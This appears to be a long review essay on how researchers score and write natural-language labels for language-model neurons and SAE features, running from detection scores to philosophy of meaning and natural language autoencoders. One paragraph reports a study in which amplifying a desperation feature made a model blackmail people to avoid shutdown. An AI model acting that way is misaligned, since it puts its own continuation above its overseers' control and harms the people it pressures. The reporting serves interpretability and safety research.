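Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the best of the GPT-2 labels. They sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether those strings fit the label.

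The neurons had an average sensitivity of 64% and an average precision of only 50%. (Huang and colleagues call these precision and recall, respectively, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron.) A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The labels did contain some information. Huang and colleagues combined the two figures into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. It averaged 0.56 for the real labels and 0.00 for labels paired with neurons at random. Labels with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). But this is limited evidence that the two scores are unrelated, because all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be small over such a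 narrow range.

Simulation can miss these errors because it tests a label on few random passages. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten passages, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The error can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

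Detection has the same weakness if the inactive passages are random. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores each label on ten random sentences that don't activate the feature. In the example above, the chance that any of them mentions 2001 would be about 1%.

Writing new examples from the label, as Huang and colleagues did, solves this problem, since about half of the examples would contain "2001". Other papers score labels this way. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the size of the difference as the score.

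These tests would catch a coffee label on a feature that doesn't respond to coffee, but probably not the label of the "coff" feature. Sentences about coffee would activate that feature, and a model writing sentences that avoid coffee is unlikely to mention a coffin. To find that the feature also activates on "coffin", researchers have to start from the inputs that activate it, as Huang and colleagues did in the other half of their test.

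### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring a label. It illustrates the problem with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets, which is active on the dogs and the cat. "Overlap" in the table is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

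| Label | Precision | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a feature fires on pets, the label "animal" scores as high on precision as "pet" does, and "dog" or "cat" scores as high on sensitivity, so identifying the right label requires both measures. Reading through a feature's top examples measures only precision, so it favours labels that are too broad.

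Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for methods that score how well a label fits a neuron. They took neurons with known labels and recorded which inputs fit each label. In one test, they deleted half of these matches at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they added random false matches until the total number of matches doubled, to imitate a label that is too broad. A good scoring method should give a lower score in both cases.

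Only five of the 18 methods reliably did so, including correlation, F1 and overlap. Many of the others failed because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, and its label fits those tokens and an equal number of others. The label's accuracy is 99.9%, but its F1 score is only 0.67.

Correlation passed when the researchers sampled inputs evenly, giving the broader label a lower score for 99.9% of neurons. It failed when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, as in the simulation score, because it then gave the broader label a lower score for 60% of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that tests based only on newly written examples favour labels that are too narrow. For example, if a model generates pictures of dogs to test the label "dogs" on a neuron that responds to pets, all the pictures will activate the neuron, and the test won't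 show that cats activate it too.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The random changes are easier to analyse than real mistakes, but Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the random additions with real broader categories.

### FADE's four measures

No single score captures all the ways a label can fail, so Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four:

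- *Clarity*: a language model writes texts from the label. Do they activate the feature more than ordinary texts do?
- *Responsiveness*: a language model rates ordinary texts for how well they fit the label. Do the ones that fit activate the feature more than the ones that don't?
- *Purity*: among the same rated texts, do the strongest activations come only from texts that fit the label?
- *Faithfulness*: when researchers change the feature's activation, does the model write more about what the label describes?

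Clarity and responsiveness compare every text that fits the label with every text that doesn't. If the fitting text activates the feature more in a share *p* of the pairs, the score is |2*p* − 1|. A share of 50%, as expected by chance, scores 0, and a share of 75% scores 0.5. Purity averages the feature's precision over all possible activation thresholds. Faithfulness measures how much researchers can increase the share of the model's texts that fit the label by adjusting the feature, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If 10% of the texts fit with the feature switched off and 28% fit at the most effective setting, the score is (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.2.

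One feature responded to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the ordinary texts that activated the feature contained the word. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts writes about clothing instead of using the idiom.

Puri and colleagues then checked how well simulation scores predict the four measures, using published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

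The published labels for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B had an average clarity of 0.43 in a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.29 in one of about 65,000. Rewriting the labels with a better prompt and cleaner data raised these averages to 0.57 and 0.46. So the way the labels were written explains some of the poor fit, but the larger dictionary was still harder to label. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

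Faithfulness was low throughout, at 0.13 to 0.17 for these SAE features and about 0.01 for neurons in the same model. The measure does not count it as a match when a feature *suppresses* the topic in its label, so it underrates some labels. Even so, most labels based on what activates a feature seem to describe poorly what the feature does.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-2 work, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. "Full stops" would perfectly describe what activates the neuron in both cases, but nobody could tell from that label which of the two the neuron does.

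Huang and colleagues tested whether the GPT-2 neurons carry the information their labels describe. One planned test for a "years" label gives the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but sets the neuron to the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, choosing which neurons to change by how well their labels had scored. On most tasks, changing these neurons worked no better than changing randomly chosen ones.

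None of the neurons tested could change the model's answer on its own, but choosing neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words worked much better than choosing them by label. The activations therefore contained information about which neurons mattered that was missing from the labels.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead write labels from what a feature does to the output. One of their methods multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token predictions. This gives the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, and a language model summarises them in a label. A second method amplifies the feature on random prompts and records which tokens become more likely.

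One example is a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance and makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither description is much use alone, but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

To score labels on the output side, they amplified the feature, and separately two other features, while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels based on outputs usually did better on this test, while those based on activating examples usually did better on the input side. Combining both kinds of information gave the best overall results. Puri and colleagues found the same trade-off, with output-based labels scoring higher on faithfulness (0.29 against 0.21) and lower on clarity (0.38 against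 0.57).

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels by hand for a sample of 100 SAE features. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear connection. All the labels had already passed both tests, so the sample may understate how often input and output labels disagree.

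Paulo and colleagues score output labels by amplifying a feature while the model writes. They then measure how much the probability that a second model assigns to the label rises when it reads the result instead of normal text. They hold the strength of the intervention constant because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description fit the inputs that activated it. In the layer they studied, features with poor input labels tended to have slightly better output labels. A low detection score can therefore mean that researchers described a feature's inputs when its effect on the output would have been easier to describe.

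*From Input to Output* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting an interpretation as successful only if it passes separate input, output and functional tests. For input, it must score at least 0.8 both for covering what activates the feature and for excluding borderline cases.

Looking at the output tokens isn't always enough. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features in an Anthropic model that both seem to be about the colour green. They respond to similar text, promote similar words, and are both active when the model is given the question "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing feature B changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing feature A has no effect.

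The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each feature affects. Feature A mostly connects to features for colour codes in programming, while feature B mostly connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". To test a prediction based on these connections, they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed feature A. The answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

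They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one in each group changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the activating examples alone, 0.446 with the promoted tokens added, and 0.355 with the later features added as well. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the groups because their features looked alike. For features like these, the usual evidence for a label predicted which one mattered hardly better than guessing.

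Differences between features with similar descriptions can matter for safety research. Anthropic found several features related to desperation and amplified them in a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one of the features made the model resort to blackmail. Its connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing desperation.

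### Descriptive collision

"Green" was a reasonable label for both of Anthropic's features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this *descriptive collision*, where several features have the same label. It is the opposite of polysemanticity.

McCann analysed 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The features came from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The researchers had used only 235 different labels and had given 101 features the same one, "plural nouns". In total, 593 of the features (82%) shared a label with at least one other feature.

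To measure how much a label narrows down which feature it refers to, McCann uses information theory. Picking out one of *N* equally likely features takes log₂ *N* bits, or about 9.50 bits for 722 features. If *n* features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ *n* bits to find the right one. A unique label leaves 0 bits, and a label with eight features leaves 3. The information that labels provide is therefore

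I = log₂ *N* − Σ (*n*/*N*) log₂ *n*

where the sum runs over all the labels. It comes to 2.85 bits, so the labels provide 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features. "Plural nouns" accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101 ≈ 0.93 of those bits, which is about a third of the total.

These figures come from an unusual collection, in which many features concern singular and plural nouns and verbs and so would share labels more often than features picked at random. McCann also pools features from two models and many layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from at least 18 different places, an average of at most about six per place, so knowing the layer narrows the choice considerably. Some features in the same place do share a label, such as ten labelled "she".

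The labels also averaged only three words and left out some of what the researchers knew. Some had notes attached. For "plural nouns", the notes mention algebra, scientific and coding contexts, and features that predict "are" or "were". McCann's calculation leaves out these notes. It also treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, which makes the labels seem more informative than they are. McCann expects language models to give different features the same label even more often, but hasn't tested this.

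### Whether scoring can detect collisions

McCann proves that two features must get the same detection score if they have the same label and are active on exactly the same test passages. This result is rather weak, because no description of what activates two such features could separate them on that test.

Two features can also share a label but be active on different texts. Suppose one "plural nouns" feature responds to all plural nouns and another only to those in algebra. The label can't have perfect precision and sensitivity for both because it is too broad for the algebra feature. That feature's sensitivity will be low if the test includes plural nouns from ordinary prose, so a thorough test would reveal an ordinary error in the label. Detection with random passages could still miss the error if they contain few suitable examples, though this is less likely for plural nouns than for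 a rare topic.

McCann proposes a more direct test called discrimination scoring. For each feature, researchers find its neighbours, the other features most often active on the same texts. They then take one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and a judge decides which fits the first feature's label better. A label that fits both equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes about 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann hasn't yet tried it.

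How hard it is to pick out a feature's description depends on the alternatives. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) has a judge pick the description out of five, but the other four come from randomly chosen features. A vague description could pass that test easily, since most of the alternatives would be about something else.

McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work: dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This seems like a mistake, because an accurate "plural nouns" label shared by 100 features would lose 99% of its score, and a labeller could avoid the penalty by rewording each label slightly. Different wording doesn't make labels informative, as the five coffee features in layer 18 of Llama show. Their labels were all different but mostly failed to tell them apart.

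### Which claims need a unique label

A label can be true of more than one feature. Whether this is a problem depends on what someone uses the label for.

If a "plural nouns" feature has high precision, we can infer from its activation that a text contains plural nouns, even if 100 other features have the same label. The claim that a model represents plural nouns at all doesn't require a unique label either, and several features that pass the tests would be better evidence for it than one.

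Knowing about other features with the same label helps when claiming that something is absent. One Arabic feature may respond where another doesn't, so a check that a text contains no Arabic should include all of them. Their shared label makes them easier to find.

A feature's layer and its number in the SAE's dictionary are enough to identify which feature an experiment changed, but the number doesn't carry over to a retrained SAE. To repeat the experiment there, a researcher could look for the matching feature by comparing directions. The label "plural nouns" alone might not be enough, because it could fit many different features.

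A label needs to distinguish between features when someone uses it to predict something that differs between them. An example is the claim "The model uses its plural-noun feature to choose 'are' over 'is'." McCann suggests reading such claims as being about *one of* the features with that label. This is more accurate, but it doesn't specify which feature to suppress to change the verb.

Discrimination scoring wouldn't always settle this, because it compares features only by the texts that activate them. Anthropic's two green features were active on the same word in the same question. To tell such features apart, researchers would have to suppress each one and check whether its label predicts what changes.

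## Why some features resist description in words

Many published feature labels could be better. Puri and colleagues got clearer ones by changing the prompt and cleaning the data, and longer labels would distinguish some of the features now labeled "plural nouns". But such improvements might not always lead to a full description, which would specify when a feature is active and how strongly, how it affects later computation, and how it differs from other features.

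A feature may be hard to describe for at least four reasons. People may have no word for what it responds to. Several descriptions may fit all the evidence. The inputs that activate the feature may have no defining property in common. What the feature does may depend on which other features are active. In each case, a sceptic can reply that we lack a description only because our tools are weak, but this reply is more convincing for some of these reasons than for others.

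### Concepts without a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers need neologisms, or new words, to understand AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans and machines divide up the world differently. Each has concepts that the other lacks, and even a concept they seem to share, such as sentiment, differs between them.
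2. To understand or control a machine, people have to refer to its concepts and convey their own. Interpretability is therefore a communication problem.
3. Existing words express human concepts. Someone who calls a neuron a "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.
4. The exact computation is too detailed to be useful, and a paragraph of explanation is too clumsy to repeat each time. A good word leaves out most of the detail but is still informative.
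5. Researchers should therefore coin words for machine concepts, and for human concepts they want machines to learn.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim treat as a premise. One of their examples is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert Go players. They expect such differences between people and machines to grow as machines overtake people at more tasks.

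They largely accept the objection that existing words are enough, agreeing that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length. They reply that people need short words to think with and build on, as "house" gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but it means that a missing word makes a description long rather than impossible.

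### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They froze everything else, so training could change only the list of numbers representing that word. Each training example had a question ending in "Give me a [new word] answer", an answer with some quality, such as being short, and an ordinary answer without it. Training adjusted these numbers until the model was more likely to produce answers with that quality than ordinary ones.

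They then asked the model what the word meant. In one version it listed synonyms. In another it answered twelve open questions, and a second model condensed the answers into a description. To test the result, they put the synonym or description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the behaviour came back:

score = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training data − ordinary behaviour)

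For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for a "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for one such word. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, closing 65% of the gap.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
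| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, while single synonyms did much worse. That fits the idea that length can make up for a missing word. English can describe the "like" concept perfectly well ("use the word 'like' a lot"), so the large gap there arose because the model didn't produce that description.

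A description can also score highly without being accurate. The description for "wrong answers" was an instruction to give random words, cut sentences short and make spelling mistakes. Following it made the model's answers even more wrong than the training data, but the instruction doesn't describe what "wrong" means.

Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect. The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. This is some evidence that models use words differently from people, though a person asked for "a lack answer" might also answer briefly.

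All seven concepts already had English descriptions, because the researchers used English instructions to generate the training answers. A harder case was a word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. This definition is exact, but it doesn't tell anyone how to write such an answer. Gemma succeeded 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt, compared with 67% with the new word. The word evidently captured something that the examples didn't convey, but a good long description might have worked too.

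Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier trained a word on Gemma's own ratings, to stand for whatever Gemma considers a good answer. Gemma gave answers that were "extremely" good in this sense an average rating of 3.8, and "extremely not" good ones 3.2. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. So using a word in new sentences can reveal part of its meaning, even if nobody could define it beforehand.

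Plain English instructions can work about as well as new words, or better. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared the two methods on Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction scored 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. When both new words were in one prompt, the score for suiting children fell to 23.4%, which counts against the argument that words are valuable because they combine. Hewitt and colleagues had better results with combinations.

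When Park and colleagues asked the model to describe the child-friendly word, it sometimes made up other words, such as "poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to produce the new word, which had appeared only in questions. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers a model uses to produce the word, so that the word can appear in answers.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

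Chess may be a better place to look for concepts without names. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

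They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that it had considered. For each pair they looked for a direction **v** that satisfied

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations along the better and worse lines. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weights.

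The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked the concept could learn it from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that AlphaZero's games account for a concept's direction better than human games did, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a label or explanation. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

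| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, adds that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

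The grandmasters may instead have improved because they learned to look for strange moves in general, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters already look for unusual ideas all the time. They did run such a comparison with earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from puzzles about a concept than from random positions.

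Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any label oversimplifies. Another concept covers two positions. In the first, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which makes a later queen sacrifice possible. In the second, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. A strong player can explain either plan, but they say it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, but four puzzles are too few to show that there is a single concept to learn.

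If a missing word is the only problem, a longer description should fix it. A new word would make the concept easier to refer to, and more examples can teach it without any description. The objection about weak tools is therefore strong in this case. People coin words when they need them, as with "doomscrolling", and a chess concept may be undescribed only because no one has written a good chapter about it yet.

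### Several descriptions that fit the evidence

A feature that is active on Dallas, Houston and El Paso might stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large southern cities in general. Some of this uncertainty comes from having too few examples. If the feature is inactive on Atlanta, it probably doesn't stand for large southern cities, and if it is active on the Alamo, it isn't limited to the three cities.

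Suppose a feature that seems to stand for Texas is also active on one in ten mentions of Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma. We could say that it stands for Texas and is sometimes active on Tulsa by mistake, or that it stands for "Texas, or Tulsa in certain passages" and all its activations are correct. Examining more passages would show which mentions of Tulsa activate it, but not whether those activations are mistakes.

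Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second description. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with the version the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. A state in someone's brain usually occurs when they see a dog, but a horse in poor light can cause it too. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. The dog is also only one cause in a chain that includes the light it reflects and the image on the retina, so why does the state stand for the dog rather than the light or the image? Similarly, one could ask whether a feature in a language model stands for coffee or for the word "coffee".

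Precision and sensitivity therefore depend on the label chosen for a feature. If 10% of an Arabic feature's activations are false alarms, they are false alarms only relative to the label "Arabic script". A label that listed everything that activates the feature would score perfectly by definition.

Fodor's own answer is that mistakes depend on correct cases, but not the other way around. Horses cause a state that represents dogs only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if horses didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this answer to a 1987 book and a refined version from 1990. It's hard to turn this into a test because it concerns what would happen if the system worked differently.

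Landau and Keren place more emphasis on a state's function. On this view, associated with the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and how the rest of the system uses the state shows what that function is. Williams and colleagues likewise define content as the condition that makes sense of how internal states affect one another.

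In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) describes earlier work that traced how a model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". A Texas feature becomes active and makes "Austin" more likely. If our imagined feature works this way, "Texas" explains its role better than a list of cities does. This role also gives us a reason to call the feature's activation on Tulsa a mistake, since activating there would push the model towards Austin when the right answer is Oklahoma City.

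It's less clear where a network's functions come from, because Millikan's account relies on evolution and networks don't evolve in that sense. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person, created by accident in a lightning strike. If functions come from history, Swampman's thoughts aren't about anything at first, though they have all the same causes and effects as the original's. By the same reasoning, a network that got its weights by chance could differ in content from an identical one that got them by training, and no test on the two networks would reveal the difference.

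Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's view that learning and feedback can also give states a function. Training gives a network plenty of feedback, but a language model's training rewards predicting text rather than being right about geography. If articles about Texas often mention Tulsa, a feature active on both may help the model predict text better. The activation on Tulsa could then be part of the feature's function after all.

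Philosophers disagree about how much these theories have achieved. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, recounts a conversation in which three philosophers linked to Rutgers University said nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The author thought the theories had at least made important progress.

More data and better tracing can rule out many descriptions of a feature, including some that seem impossible to tell apart. "Texas" and "the state whose capital is Austin" refer to the same place, but a story in which Texas moves its capital to Houston might distinguish the two descriptions. A new word for the feature wouldn't help, because people could disagree about its meaning in the same way. A longer description could list every case, but it couldn't show which ones were mistakes.

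Weak tools therefore explain the uncertainty about Atlanta but not all of the uncertainty about Tulsa. Even with a complete record of the feature's causes and effects, we might still have to choose what counts as an error. This may not matter much in practice, because someone who wants to detect Texas can decide that Tulsa is an error and count how often it happens.

### Categories without a definition

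In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many have winners, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win anything. Some need skill and others only luck. He concluded that games resemble each other the way members of a family do, through overlapping similarities, none of which is shared by all of them.

Games may be typical in this respect. Grindrod recounts Fodor's argument that philosophers looking for definitions had found few that worked beyond those of "bachelor" and "vixen". Grindrod suggests that features might do better, because a feature can contribute to a word's meaning by degrees, while in a traditional definition a property is either part of the meaning or not.

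A simple formula shows how a feature could respond to such a category. Suppose there are six properties that games often have, each with a value of 1 if present and 0 if absent, and that the feature's activation is

ReLU(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − 2)

The feature is active whenever at least three of the six properties are present. No single property is necessary, and one game may have only the first three while another has only the last three, so the two share none. A list of the ways to qualify would need 20 combinations of three. With 20 properties and a minimum of ten, it would need 184,756 combinations of ten.

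The formula is short and exact, as is the encoder formula of every SAE feature, so there is always a condition for a feature being active. But people may not be able to state that condition using a few properties they recognise.

Grindrod discusses two features from the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied that show how hard it can be to tell what a feature represents. Both were active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The human label for one is "Words predicting me/myself/I ?", including the question mark. An automated label instead mentions first-person pronouns, actions and words about the passage of time, with examples such as "kickstart", "my" and "halfway". The feature may be a family resemblance category, a mixture of unrelated things, or something simple that nobody has noticed.

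The other feature's automated label describes physical actions and states involving force or effort, which doesn't fit "growing grim about the mouth" very well. When Grindrod looked at the feature's strongest examples, such as "his knees flexed" and "eyes fluttered shut", they seemed to be verbs used with a part of the body. That description is simpler and also fits "growing grim about the mouth". A feature can therefore seem to lack a definition until someone finds the right one.

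People also recognise things they can't define. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face without being able to say how. The grandmasters may have done something similar when they learned from AlphaZero's examples. But a rule can exist even if people can't state it. Faces have measurable proportions that software can use to tell them apart, even if the people who recognise those faces can't describe the proportions.

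If a category has no defining property, more data will make its boundaries clearer but won't produce a definition. A longer description can fit the category more closely by adding more similarities and exceptions. A new word for the category would work well, as the word "game" does. Children learn "game" from examples and then use it for games they've never seen. Knowing the new word still wouldn't let anyone predict whether an odd new case would activate the feature.

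When a particular feature resists description, weak tools are a plausible explanation, because it's very hard to show that no simple definition exists. But weak tools could explain every case only if every useful category had a simple definition, and some ordinary words seem to lack one.

### Effects that depend on other features

A feature's effect can also depend on which other features are active. Suppose that features A and B, with values a and b, both affect a later unit whose value is ReLU(a + b − 1). If each feature is either 0 or 1, switching on A raises the unit from 0 to 1 when B is active and has no effect when B is inactive. An accurate description of A's effect on the unit therefore has to mention B. The effects of Anthropic's green features also depended on context, since suppressing the one linked to colour codes mattered for the hex question but not for the one about grass.

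The difficulty is older than language models. *Codebook Features* (2023) notes that researchers have tried to extract rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. They found that concepts were spread across many units, so that "a holistic analysis of the entire vector may be necessary". SAEs are supposed to avoid this problem by splitting activations into parts that people can study one at a time.

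Grindrod doubts that the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are units of meaning, though the argument doesn't address what effects they have. Language models place words with similar meanings close together, and Grindrod takes this as support for holism, the view that words get their meanings at least partly from their relations to other words. SAEs suggest an alternative, in which a word's meaning is made up of features. "King", for example, might combine features for *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*.

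Reconstructing the activations for "king" from features doesn't prove that the features mean anything. Grindrod compares it to printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting every sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, and one could rebuild the words from a shared stock of strips, but the strips wouldn't mean anything.

Four features were active on "growing", and they don't look much like parts of its meaning. One responds to forms of "grow" and already covers most of what the word means. It was at 45% of its maximum, while the other three were between 8% and 15% of theirs. Grindrod concludes that features are on the same level as words and belong in the same network of similarities.

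If that's right, a full description of a feature has to include its relations to other features and words. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that such views make meanings unstable, because there is no obvious way to compare meanings across networks. Grindrod answers that a word means the same in two models to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. Features could be compared in the same way, though retrained SAEs often contain different features.

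The proposal also requires a countable set of features, but directions are continuous, so there is always another between any two. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning. This reply relies on human intuitions about meaning, which would be a poor guide if machines have concepts we lack.

Some dependence between features comes from the SAE rather than the model. After feature absorption, for example, describing the general feature correctly requires knowing which specific features have taken over some of its cases. Grindrod notes that a larger SAE may also replace separate features for three colours and two shapes with six combined ones, such as "blue square". Whether there is a "blue" feature to describe then depends on the size of the SAE.

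The objection about weak tools has some support here. Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, reduce both problems by training nested groups of features so that some have to be general. But Grindrod's sample of their most general features still included one for error handling in a particular kind of compiled code. A better SAE also couldn't remove dependence that comes from the model's own computation, as in the example with A and B.

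A new word for feature A would not describe B. A longer description could mention B, and would be complete if B were the only other feature that mattered. If ten other features mattered, each either on or off, there would be 1,024 combinations to describe, though a simple rule might cover them all. More data would help if it came from interventions on several features at once, but testing even just the pairs in a layer with 32,000 features would mean trying about 512 million combinations.

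## Identifying an internal state without explaining it

Labels describe one feature at a time, but researchers can also have a language model describe a whole activation, meaning the full list of numbers at one layer for one token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to do this and test the descriptions. One model describes the activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores.

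The pair of models is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). NLAs have produced some striking results, but people disagree about what a good score shows. A description might be enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does.

### How an NLA works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained NLAs for three of the company's models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

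- The *verbaliser* reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation. The activation itself takes the place of one of the prompt's tokens, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages about it.
- The *reconstructor* has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

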